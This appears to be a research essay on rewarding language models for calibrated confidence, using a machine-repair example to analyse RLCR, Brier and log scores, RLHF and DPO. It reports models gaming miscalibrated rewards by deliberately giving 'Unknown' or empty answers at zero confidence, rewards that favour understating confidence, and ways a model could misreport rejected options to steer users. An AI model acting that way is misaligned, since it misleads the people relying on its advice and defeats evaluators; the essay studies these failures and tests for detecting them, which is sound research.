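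In the repair case, the threshold was 0.15 because an attempt cost $150 and a new machine $1,000. If the cost of an attempt instead varies evenly from nothing to $1,000 across users, and each user makes the attempt only if the model's stated confidence justifies the cost, their average gain in thousands of dollars is rc − r²/2, which is half the RLCR reward. A model that maximises this reward therefore also maximises the average gain for people deciding whether to follow its recommendation.

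### Why the weight on calibration matters

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might weight it more heavily, with the reward c − *w*(r − c)² and *w* above 1. Honesty is still strictly best for any one answer, but an honest model's expected reward, p − *w*p(1 − p), no longer always rises with the chance of success, p.

| Chance of success | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
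| 0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.045 | −0.0925 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

At w = 3, an option with a 5% chance of success has a higher expected reward than one with a 30% chance. The model would still recommend repair A over repair B, since the expected reward is −0.25 for A and about −0.31 for B. But it would do better to recommend a third repair that it knows can't work and state a confidence of zero. In general, a certain failure has a higher expected reward than any option whose chance of success is below 1 − 1/w, which is one half at w = 2 and two thirds at w = 3.

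The model went wrong because it held a negative number of shares in its recommendation's success. With weight *w* and confidence *r*, it holds 1 − w + 2wr shares. At w = 3 and r = 0.05, this is −1.7 shares, so the model earns 1.7 less if its recommendation succeeds than if it fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer's characterisation rules out such *short-selling*, because an expert who profits from failure may recommend an action that is likely to fail. Under a pure Brier penalty, the model holds 2r − 1 shares, which is negative whenever its confidence is below one half. This is why it recommended the worst repair from a list of unpromising ones.

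*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a general test for any smooth reward that assigns f(r) to a right answer and g(r) to a wrong one, where r is the stated confidence. Honest confidence maximizes expected reward, and that maximum never falls as the chance of success rises, if and only if two conditions hold. First, f′(r)/(r − 1) must equal g′(r)/r, with neither ratio ever positive. Second, as the stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer must still earn at least as much as a wrong one. Under the weighted Brier penalty, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − w and a wrong one earns 0, so the weight w can't exceed 1.

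They also tested whether a model would exploit the loophole in real training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, which made some questions much harder than others. When they rewarded only correctness, accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions was 63%, 43% and 21%. Adding a Brier penalty with a weight of 1 barely changed accuracy (63%, 42% and 20%), but a weight of 2 lowered it to 53%, 23% and 10%. The losses were proportionally greatest on hard questions, as one would expect if the model was giving up when it was unlikely to be right. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

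On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems, a weight of 2 reduced accuracy to zero, while a weight of 1 kept it between 38% and 51%. But a weight of 2 did almost no harm on an easier maths set or on the unmodified HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines when a model exploits the loophole, so a developer who sees no harm from such a reward on one dataset could still find it on another.

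Removing the bonus has more predictable effects. Damani and colleagues took a model that RLVR had already trained to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and continued training it with only the Brier penalty. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

The logarithmic score carries the same risk even with a bonus of 1. An answer that is certain to be wrong can then earn more on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues showed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. When trained with the log score, it almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, while the model trained with the Brier score guessed right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however,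 the log score reached 59.5% accuracy without this collapse. Tan and colleagues found that multiplying the log term by about 0.19 kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone. At that weight, the risk exists only for confidences below 1 in 203.

### Does calibration cost accuracy in practice?

The RLCR theorem identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but training may not reach it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that correctness and calibration conflict during training, so that progress on one undoes some of the progress on the other. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses are also more often correct. A training step that makes correct responses more likely will then tend to make confident ones more likely too, while better calibration requires average confidence to fall. This is compatible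 with the theorem, which compares finished policies and does not describe how training moves from one to another.

Ma and colleagues address this by separately rewarding the reasoning and answer for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration. On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way was as accurate as with correctness-only training and 4.3% more accurate than with RLCR. Its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model.

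Separating the rewards also stops the confidence reward from acting directly on the choice of answer. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-expert version, one expert recommends an action and receives a share of the result, while the other forecasts the outcome and is rewarded with a Brier score. The forecaster can't change the recommendation after it is made, so the user can safely ask for the whole distribution of outcomes. The separation is less complete in a language model because both rewards train the same network. Damani and colleagues tried something similar by applying the Brier penalty only to the text after the answer, and accuracy stayed at 62.0% with a calibration error of 0.08.

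Ma and colleagues' method scores confidence partly against how often the model's sampled responses to the same question are correct. This makes the training signal less noisy, but it pulls the model's stated confidence towards its success rate on the question and away from the chance that this particular answer is right. Tan and colleagues add that the method's confidence reward, which uses the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, is not a proper scoring rule.

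*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared RLCR with correctness-only training for three models trained on maths problems. With RLCR, accuracy on maths was lower by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On other subjects, accuracy was lower for Qwen2.5-7B but higher for the other two models. RLCR improved calibration in every case.

Their own method, RL-ARC, has the model report a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. It subtracts two further penalties from the RLCR reward. One applies when the answer is right and grows with the gap between the two confidences, and the other applies when the answer is wrong and grows with the confidence in the reasoning. RL-ARC had lower calibration errors than RLCR for all three models, on maths and on other subjects. For Qwen2.5-7B, the calibration error outside maths fell from 0.20 to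 0.16, and accuracy rose from 46.0% to 47.3%.

But the extra penalties give the model an incentive to understate its confidence. Suppose both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model believes its answer has a 0.5 chance of being right. Its average reward is then highest if it states a confidence of 0.4 in the answer and 0.2 in the reasoning. Lowering an overconfident model's stated confidence will improve its calibration, but the reward no longer favours reporting what the model believes.

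Wu and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy when they trained Qwen3-4B on maths with the 2rc − r² reward. The model solved 75.5% of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 70.5% after correctness-only training, and its calibration error fell from 0.223 to 0.032. With a reward based on the logarithmic score, accuracy was 70.1% and calibration error was 0.075. The researchers also tried stating a risk threshold in the prompt and rewarding the model for declining to answer when its confidence was below that threshold. This failed because the model declined about equally often whatever the threshold.

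They also estimated confidence from the *critic*, a network that their training algorithm uses to predict the reward. On a harder set of maths problems, the critic was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an error of 0.061 against 0.177. On factual questions outside maths, the stated confidence had the lower error, 0.459 against 0.665, though neither is good. The model answered only about 6% of those questions correctly.

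A developer who expects a model's confidence to remain somewhat inaccurate can influence whether it is too high or too low. Tan and colleagues construct rewards that pass their test but penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction that was penalised less. A reward can pass the test and still train a model poorly. One that strongly discourages overconfidence cut accuracy on the easiest DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though in theory the model gained nothing by answering wrongly.

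In these comparisons, which all trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, rewarding calibration consistently reduced overconfidence. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of about 5 percentage points to a loss of about 20, even when the reward did not favor wrong answers. That effect depends on the model and the training data as well as the reward formula.

### No term for the rejected option

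When the model recommends repair A over repair B, the RLCR reward is 2r − r² if A works and −r² if it doesn't, where *r* is the model's reported confidence in A. Its reported confidence in B doesn't affect the reward, so misreporting it doesn't lower the reward, as one would expect from the impossibility results.

RLCR constrains the reported chance for B even less than Othman and Sandholm's original setting did. In that setting, the user took the option with the highest reported chance, so the model had to report a lower chance for B than for A to keep the user from trying B. An RLCR model names its answer directly, so it could recommend A with a confidence of 0.5, say that B has a 0.9 chance of working, and receive the same reward as if it had reported a lower chance for B.

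The HotpotQA prompt includes an instruction to mention other approaches that might lead to different answers, as part of the model's analysis of uncertainty. But the calibration reward scores only the final confidence, so a false remark about an alternative lowers the reward only if it makes the model's confidence in its chosen answer less accurate.

Damani and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in different answers to the same question was consistent. They sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence attached to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The RLCR model's total was close to 1 on HotpotQA and higher on unfamiliar datasets, though still lower there than the RLVR model's. Each confidence came from a response that recommended that answer, so the test doesn't show how confident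 the model is in one answer when it recommends another.

Damani and colleagues could have scored several answers at once because their training questions had answer keys. They scored only one because listing and scoring every possible answer is usually impractical. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends their method to several answers. But when nobody tries a repair, there is no answer key for scoring it.

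## What do RLHF and similar training teach about outputs the model did not produce?

Besides the number a model gives for repair B, its probability of recommending B might also indicate how the model evaluates B. A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write to a prompt. Training by reward changes all of these probabilities, although the model writes only a few responses to each prompt. If the changes reflected the merits of the unwritten responses, developers could learn something about B even when nothing scores the model's statements about it.

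According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), generation probabilities reflect how likely a text is, not how likely it is to be correct. If a model recommends A in 60% of its responses and B in 30%, the 30% is not an estimate of B's chance of working. Any information about that chance would have to be inferred from the generation probabilities.

In RLHF, developers call the response a rater prefers "chosen" and the other "rejected", but training uses both. A rejected option is an action that a response considers but does not recommend. Suppose two responses recommend repair A, but one dismisses repair B as hopeless and the other gives it a one-in-four chance of working. B is a rejected option in both, whichever response the rater prefers.

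### What one sampled answer teaches

Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses *policy gradients*, which make a response more likely if it earned more than a baseline and less likely if it earned less. The baseline is often the average reward. Suppose a model answers with a single letter, A, B or C, for one of three repairs. It holds a score for each letter and turns the scores into probabilities with a *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. After one sampled answer, the method changes the score of option *i* by

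η (R − b)(1ᵢ − πᵢ),

where η is the step size, R the reward, b the baseline and πᵢ the probability of recommending option *i*. The symbol 1ᵢ stands for 1 if the model sampled option *i* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model recommends A, the user tries it, and the reward is 1 if the machine runs and 0 if it doesn't. With a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0.5, the model's probability of recommending each repair changes as follows.

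| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After A works | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| After A fails | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The model becomes less likely to recommend B when A works and more likely to when A fails, but nobody has tried B in either case. The changes would be the same whether B were certain to work or to fail. When A works, the probability of recommending B falls by a fifth and that of C by only an eighth. B's falls further because the model recommended it more often to begin with, so the difference isn't evidence in favour of C.

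Over many machines of the same kind, the model will sometimes recommend B, and users will find out whether it works. The average change in an option's score is proportional to πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where πᵢ is the probability that the model recommends the option, rᵢ is the option's chance of success, and r̄ is the success rate of all the model's recommendations. If the true chances are 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.4 for C, the average changes are about +0.051, −0.050 and −0.0015. B's real chance of success therefore affects training only when the model recommends B. If the model recommended B only once in 1,000 answers, the average change in B's score would be roughly 300 times smaller.

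Even with unlimited training, the probabilities would not settle near 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the objective itself. Under idealised learning, the gap between two outcomes' log probabilities grows at a rate set by the difference in their rewards, so the better outcome eventually takes all the probability. A model that gives A a 0.5 chance and everything else less gets the most reward by recommending A every time. RLVR therefore gives models a reason to guess when they are unsure, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* notes.

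A real network differs from three separate scores because all its responses share the same parameters. In the formula given in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), each sampled response contributes to the change in any response's log-probability. Its contribution is its reward relative to the baseline times an overlap term, and the total change is the sum of these contributions. The overlap term measures how much a parameter change that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely. Under some conditions, responses with below-average rewards can lower the probability of every response in the batch, including the successful ones.

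This sharing can carry real evidence. If the model recommended B for a similar machine last week and it worked, the update may make the model more likely to recommend B for today's machine. But the overlap depends on how the network represents the two cases, so the probability of a response about B can also change because it shares phrasing with a response that earned a high reward for other reasons.

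### When the text supplies the answer

Before training a language model with rewards, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. The penalty is the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

For the three repairs, one step of this training changes each score by η(1ᵢ − πᵢ). This is the policy gradient formula with R − b set to 1, except that 1ᵢ marks the answer in the text instead of the answer the model sampled. Suppose repair logs record the fix that finally worked, which was A in 40% of cases, B in 20% and C in 40%. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, its scores change on average by −0.2η, −0.1η and +0.3η. The largest correction is to C, which the model would rarely have named. The average changes are all zero only when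 the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the logs.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the log loss as a measure of coverage, because a model must give probability to as much of the reference distribution as possible to achieve a low loss. But a model trained with policy gradients can earn the maximum reward while giving no probability to most good answers.

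Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why this kind of training should produce calibrated answers even when a model writes whole sentences. They group responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and define the model's confidence as the total probability of its most likely answer. If a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right, shifting some probability away from its most likely answers would lower its average log loss, from about 0.696 to 0.673 if we score only whether the most likely answer is right. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

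This also assumes that training finds such adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it will if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a cruder adjustment, which multiplies the probabilities of all the likelier responses by the same factor.

If manuals rarely mention B because it is old-fashioned, a model trained to match their text will learn how rarely writers mention B, which may not reflect how well it works. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap. When a user asks for a random number from a given distribution, neither pretraining nor later training specifically rewards the model for sampling at the right rates. The researchers fine-tuned 12 models on prompts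 with known target distributions, using log-score objectives. The typical sampling error fell by a factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution left out of the training, though some models became worse at arithmetic. The method needs a target for every possible output, so using it for the repairs would require already knowing B's chance of success.

### Reading rewards from a trained model

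RLHF usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximising reward alone makes a language model collapse onto a degenerate distribution. With the penalty, the best possible model is

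π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here y is a response, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the Bayesian reading, the reference probabilities are the prior and the reward acts as the evidence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

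The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so comparing the trained model's probabilities with the reference model's shows how much better one response is than another, even if the trained model hardly ever writes either. The table shows this comparison for the three repairs, with each repair's chance of success as its reward and β set to 0.1.

| Repair | Expected reward | Reference probability | Trained probability | β × log-ratio |
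|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.907 | 0.041 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.037 | −0.209 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.056 | −0.059 |

The trained model recommends B less than 4% of the time. But B's log-ratio is exactly 0.25 below A's, so anyone who knows that A works half the time can calculate that B works a quarter of the time.

This applies to recommending B, but not to what the model says about B while recommending A. Two responses that recommend A, one reporting 0.25 for B and the other 0.05, earn the same outcome reward on average. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that when two responses have equal rewards, the best possible model keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model did, whatever the value of β. The reward therefore neither improves nor damages honesty about B, and if the reference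 model gave the honest number four times as often as the false one, the trained model will too.

### Why the log-ratios may not be readable

The formula describes the optimum, but real training can stop far from it. Policy-gradient training uses rewards only for responses that the model samples. The log-ratio for a rare response may therefore depend mostly on side effects of updates to other responses.

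The strength of the penalty, β, matters too. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equal responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely. For the repairs, the same β would put the probability of recommending B at around 10⁻¹⁰⁹. No training run would sample B, so training would not adjust its probability to the value in the formula.

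Many developers leave out the penalty, and then the formula doesn't apply. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) omitted it from the RLVR experiments in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* because omitting it had become common practice. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct responses earns the maximum reward, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they state that the optimum puts all its probability on a single correct response. But the reward doesn't favour keeping a mixture over a single correct response.

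In RLHF, r(y) is the score a reward model gives to a text y. The reward model scores every text, including texts that no rater has seen, and the log-ratios can at best recover that score. Rafailov and colleagues explain that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the trained model close to the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate. The score of a response far from those texts may mean very little.

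### What a preference pair leaves open

Developers usually fit the reward model to pairwise choices with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))]).

Rewards of 2 and 1 imply that a rater will prefer the first response 73% of the time, and so do rewards of −4 and −5. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best possible model, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt.

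A perfectly fitted reward model could therefore fail to distinguish two very different machines. Suppose that A works 90% of the time and B 80% on one machine, but 20% and 10% on the other. If raters' preferences depend only on the difference in the chance of success, raters will prefer A equally strongly on both machines. That preference is enough for a user who has A's part in stock. A user without the part has to know whether B's chance of success is above 15%, the point at which an attempt is worth $150. B's chance is above that threshold only on the first machine.

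Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For each pair, the loss falls as the chosen response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. The rejected response gets its own correction, which is larger when the model currently ranks the pair incorrectly. If both responses contain arguments against a repair, that repair gets no correction of its own.

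DPO also doesn't constrain the total probability of the two responses. Halving both probabilities doesn't change the loss, so probability can move from both to responses that no rater has seen. The pair contains no information about whether those responses are good.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers can look for these effects in the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters on multiple-choice questions. *Top-answer calibration* compares the model's confidence in the option it picks with how often that option is right. *All-option calibration* makes the same comparison for every option, including those the model does not pick.

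The best-known result is from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It plots the probability the model gave each answer letter, A to D, against how often that letter was correct on part of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated across the options, and post-training, which included RLHF, made its calibration significantly worse. The plots don't separate the effect of RLHF from other post-training.

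Later work on open models finds the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pre-trained models with their post-trained versions on MMLU. The average calibration error, measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, rose from 0.06 to 0.22 after post-training, while accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. They say this error covers all four options, but some values look too high for that. For example, post-trained Gemma 3 4B has an error of 0.42 and an accuracy of 58%. A model that put all its probability on one letter and was right 58% of the time would have an error of 0.42 on its top answer, but only 0.21 across all four options.

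In another test, which clearly covers every option, the researchers showed the model each of the four answers in turn, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". The error was higher after post-training in all six pairs, rising from 0.03 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.02 to 0.65 for Gemma 3 4B. Since only one answer in four is correct, an error of 0.65 means that the model gave wrong answers, on average, a more than 50% chance of being right.

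Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models from several families, sampling 50 responses to each question. Pre-trained models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family, based on Mistral-7B, they could compare the stages of training. The pre-trained model and a version with *supervised fine-tuning*, which applies the log score to example answers, were both better calibrated than a version that had also been through DPO. We would expect this if the log score, which is a proper score, was maintaining calibration, but the comparison covers only one family.

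Yaldiz and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLVR on the same tasks. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples from either CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, or a set of prompts that a model has to classify as safe or unsafe. They also tested on a second dataset of each type. Confidence was the probability of the token that states the decision. The results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, were:

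| Tested on | Accuracy: original | Supervised | RLVR | Calibration error: original | Supervised | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6% | 91.8% | 94.4% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| XSTest | 83.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

RLVR lowered the calibration error mostly by making the models right more often, since their confidence stayed close to 1. The original models were already overconfident, so RLVR did not cause the overconfidence, but it failed to fix it. The comparison is uneven because only the RLVR models wrote out their reasoning before deciding.

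That difference could matter a great deal. In samples from the original models, between 95% and almost 100% of decisions had a probability above 0.99. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision, the model switched to that decision in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. So the decision token mostly reflects the conclusion of the written reasoning. Once a model has written three paragraphs in favour of repair A, the probability of the letter B will be close to zero, whatever the model believed about B.

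Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy is to add a log score on the decision token, where the target is the decision itself if it is right and an even spread over all the options if it is wrong. This reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.15 to 0.11, with accuracy at 82.4%. But the added score can't make the model honest about the other options. With four options and a decision that is right half the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives its decision a probability of 0.625 and each of the others 0.125. This overstates the chance that the decision is right, and it rates the other three as equally likely even if the model has information that one of them is far more plausible. A target based on the answer key could have distinguished them.

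### Collapse onto one answer

A user might learn about B by asking the model the same question a hundred times and counting how often it recommends B. This can work only if the model's answers vary. The usual measure of variation is *entropy*, which is high when probability is spread over many outputs and zero when one output has all of it. In the three-repair example, entropy was 0.90 before the update. It fell to 0.82 when A worked and rose to 0.95 when A failed.

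The example illustrates the explanation in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Rewarding an already likely output lowers entropy, while penalising it raises entropy. As a model improves, its likely outputs succeed more often, so entropy keeps falling. In the paper's experiments, entropy dropped sharply early in training unless the researchers intervened, and performance levelled off as entropy approached zero. Ma and colleagues saw a matching rise in confidence when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Average confidence on competition maths rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

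The exact mechanism behind the decline in entropy is less settled than the decline itself. *The Entropy Mechanism* reports that the predicted and measured changes in entropy matched, while *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between them and suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than developers use. *STARE* (2026) notes that sampling more randomly during training delays the collapse without preventing it.

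*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy can fall because a model has stopped making errors or dropped redundant wording, as well as because it has lost correct solutions. A more direct test for lost solutions is to sample many answers and check whether any of them is right. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends reporting this alongside single-answer accuracy, because a model can improve on one without improving on the other.

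Developers can also change the reward to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus for good responses that the reference model found unlikely, so that at the optimum all responses above a quality threshold are equally likely. This helps someone who wants several ideas. The owner of the broken machine would learn that B had passed the threshold, but not whether B was nearly as good as A.

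### Comparisons that raters cannot check

One advantage of RLHF over a reward for outcomes is that what a response says about B affects its score. RLCR doesn't score the probability given for B, but a rater would notice that it makes no sense to recommend A with a 0.5 chance of success while giving B a 0.9 chance. Raters can also check some claims about B, such as its price or whether the part is in stock. They usually can't check B's chance of success, because nobody has tried B.

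An experienced mechanic may have an opinion about B anyway. If the mechanic puts B's chance at 0.05 and the model believes 0.25, the model will get a better rating by reporting 0.05. Training on such ratings moves the model's report away from its own belief and towards the mechanic's. This may make the report more accurate if the mechanic knows better, but it doesn't make the model more honest.

A rater with no opinion about B can judge only the writing. Suppose raters compare two responses that both recommend A. One says B would almost certainly fail, and the other honestly gives B a one-in-four chance of success. If raters prefer the first response 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward difference of log 1.5, or about 0.41. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the model that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by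 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model gave the honest response twice as often, the trained model would give the dismissive one about 29 times as often. An outcome reward alone would have left this ratio unchanged, because both responses recommend A.

If raters can't tell which machines B would work on, they will have this preference for all of them. The model then learns to dismiss B whether it believes the chance that B will work is 0.05 or 0.45, so the user can't tell the two cases apart from what it says. A careful rater who penalised unsupported certainty would discourage these dismissals, but would still be rewarding how the model writes rather than whether its statements match its beliefs.

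Some evidence suggests that reward models often favour highly confident responses whether or not they are correct (Leng and others, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues). That finding concerns confidence in the answer a response gives, so extending it to confident dismissals of other options is an inference. Experiments would need to test whether trained models make misleading statements of this kind.

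## Do models misreport the options they reject?

A reward that depends only on repair A's result doesn't directly affect what the model reports for repair B. If raters who like confident dismissals set the reward, the model learns to rate repair B lower, so the two rewards should lead to different errors.

If the reward puts no pressure on the report on B, the report may stay as accurate as pretraining made it, or it may drift as a side effect of updates aimed at other outputs. The reward doesn't push this drift in either direction, so a model that becomes more assertive in general could overstate B as easily as understate it. But if training rewards a persuasive case for the recommendation, the model should rate B too low when it recommends A, and rate the same repair on the same machine higher when it recommends B.

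Researchers could test for this bias by changing the price of A's part, which can change the recommendation but not B's chance of working. If the model reports about 0.25 for B at either price, its recommendation isn't affecting the number. If it reports 0.10 when it rejects B and 0.40 when it recommends B, it is adjusting the number to support its recommendation. The reward may not have caused this gap, since people also understate the merits of options they reject, and a model could have learned the habit from their writing. Comparing the model before and after reward training would help to separate the two explanations.

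### How a model could learn to steer choices

A third kind of error comes from the steering incentive. A model graded on ordinary accuracy scores higher by giving a falsely low number for the repair it rates best, so that the user tries the more predictable one.

Training on old repair logs wouldn't directly teach a model to misreport the options it rejects. The model can't influence which repair somebody tried, because the log already records it, and each update only moves the prediction towards the recorded result. Hudson lists four ways a model could still come to choose its predictions for their effects. The list is about *performative prediction*, the general case where a forecast influences the event it predicts, but it applies equally to advice.

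A model might come to steer by searching over the predictions it could make and picking the one with the highest expected score, either because its developers built it to search or because it learned to. Even without search, a company that tried out many advisers and kept the one with the best accuracy score could end up with one that steers. A model trained only on historical data might also start to steer once it is deployed and can take into account that people act on its predictions. Developers might also one day build powerful models by some process other than gradient updates, and then the reassurance about repair logs would no longer apply.

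Reinforcement learning on live outcomes would be a more direct route to misreporting than any of these. If users try whichever repair has the higher report, and the model is rewarded for its accuracy on that repair, reports that steer users to the worse repair receive more reward on average. Policy-gradient updates make such reports more likely, whether or not the model represents what it is doing.

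### Calibration beyond the top answer

Most calibration tests could not detect these errors. In the usual procedure, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes, the model states its confidence only in the answer it gives.

Suppose a workshop has 1,000 machines, and for each machine exactly one of three repairs (A, B or C) will work. The model recommends A every time and reports probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The workshop then tries all three repairs on every machine.

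| Repair | Reported chance | Actual frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (recommended) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on its top answer, but its average calibration error across all options is 0.17, and it ranks B and C in the wrong order. A user who tries A, sees it fail and has time for a second attempt is even worse off. Either B or C must work, so the model's reports imply that B will work with probability 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, when the true probability is 0.05/0.4, or 0.125.

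*Decision calibration* tests whether people who choose according to the reports get, on average, the results the reports led them to expect. If an attempt costs $150 and a new machine costs $1,000, a user who has A's part expects to pay $550 on average, and does. A user without A's part who can make only one attempt will choose B and expect to pay $850, but will pay $1,100 on average, when C would have cost $800. The model is therefore decision-calibrated for the first kind of user but not the second. Anyone who runs this test has to specify which users it covers, because a test that covers only people who follow the recommendation can't reveal the error about B.

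None of these measures can distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, because that also requires an estimate of what the model believes about B.

### Why recorded outcomes mislead

Companies that deploy advisers collect many outcomes, including some for B, because the model sometimes recommends it. But those outcomes come from cases where B looked best.

Suppose one machine in ten has a worn seal. B works 70% of the time on those machines and 10% of the time on the rest, while A works half the time on all of them. A model with accurate estimates of these rates recommends B only for worn seals, so B's success rate in the log is 70%. For every other machine, the model recommends A and honestly reports 0.10 for B. An auditor who compared those reports with the log would wrongly accuse the model of understating B's chance of success. If the model instead reported 0.70 for B on every machine, its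 reports would appear accurate when checked against the log.

Even complete records can appear to show a bias when the model is reporting honestly. Suppose that two repairs each work half the time, and that the model's estimate for each is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low at random. It recommends the repair with the higher estimate and reports both estimates honestly. At least one of the two estimates is too high in three cases out of four, so the recommended repair gets an average report of 0.55 and the rejected one gets 0.45. The model appears to favour its own recommendation, but only because it was more likely to recommend a repair that it had overestimated. A small average shortfall for rejected options is therefore not good evidence of distortion. To show distortion, a study has to find that the model's reported estimate for an option changes with its recommendation while the evidence stays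 the same.

Weighting the recorded results can correct for selection only if each option had a known, nonzero chance of being chosen in every kind of case, which requires random choice.

### Checks that need no random choice

In software, developers can test both the recommended option and the rejected one. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) considers two fixes for a bug and recommends the first. Its developers save the files, have the agent apply the first fix and run the tests. They then restore the files and repeat the process with the second fix. The user still gets the recommended fix, and the developers can score the agent's report on each one.

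A modest number of reruns can expose a large error. If the model reports a 0.05 chance of success for the rejected fix in each of 20 separate tasks, and those reports are accurate, about one fix should work. Five or more would work fewer than three times in a thousand. If the real rate is 0.25, about five will work.

The rerun is a fair test only if the saved state includes everything that matters. An agent that sends emails or changes somebody else's database can't undo those actions. The result also depends on how well this agent carries out the rejected fix, and it may do a worse job with a fix it has just argued against. Reruns can't be used on patients or on most physical machines.

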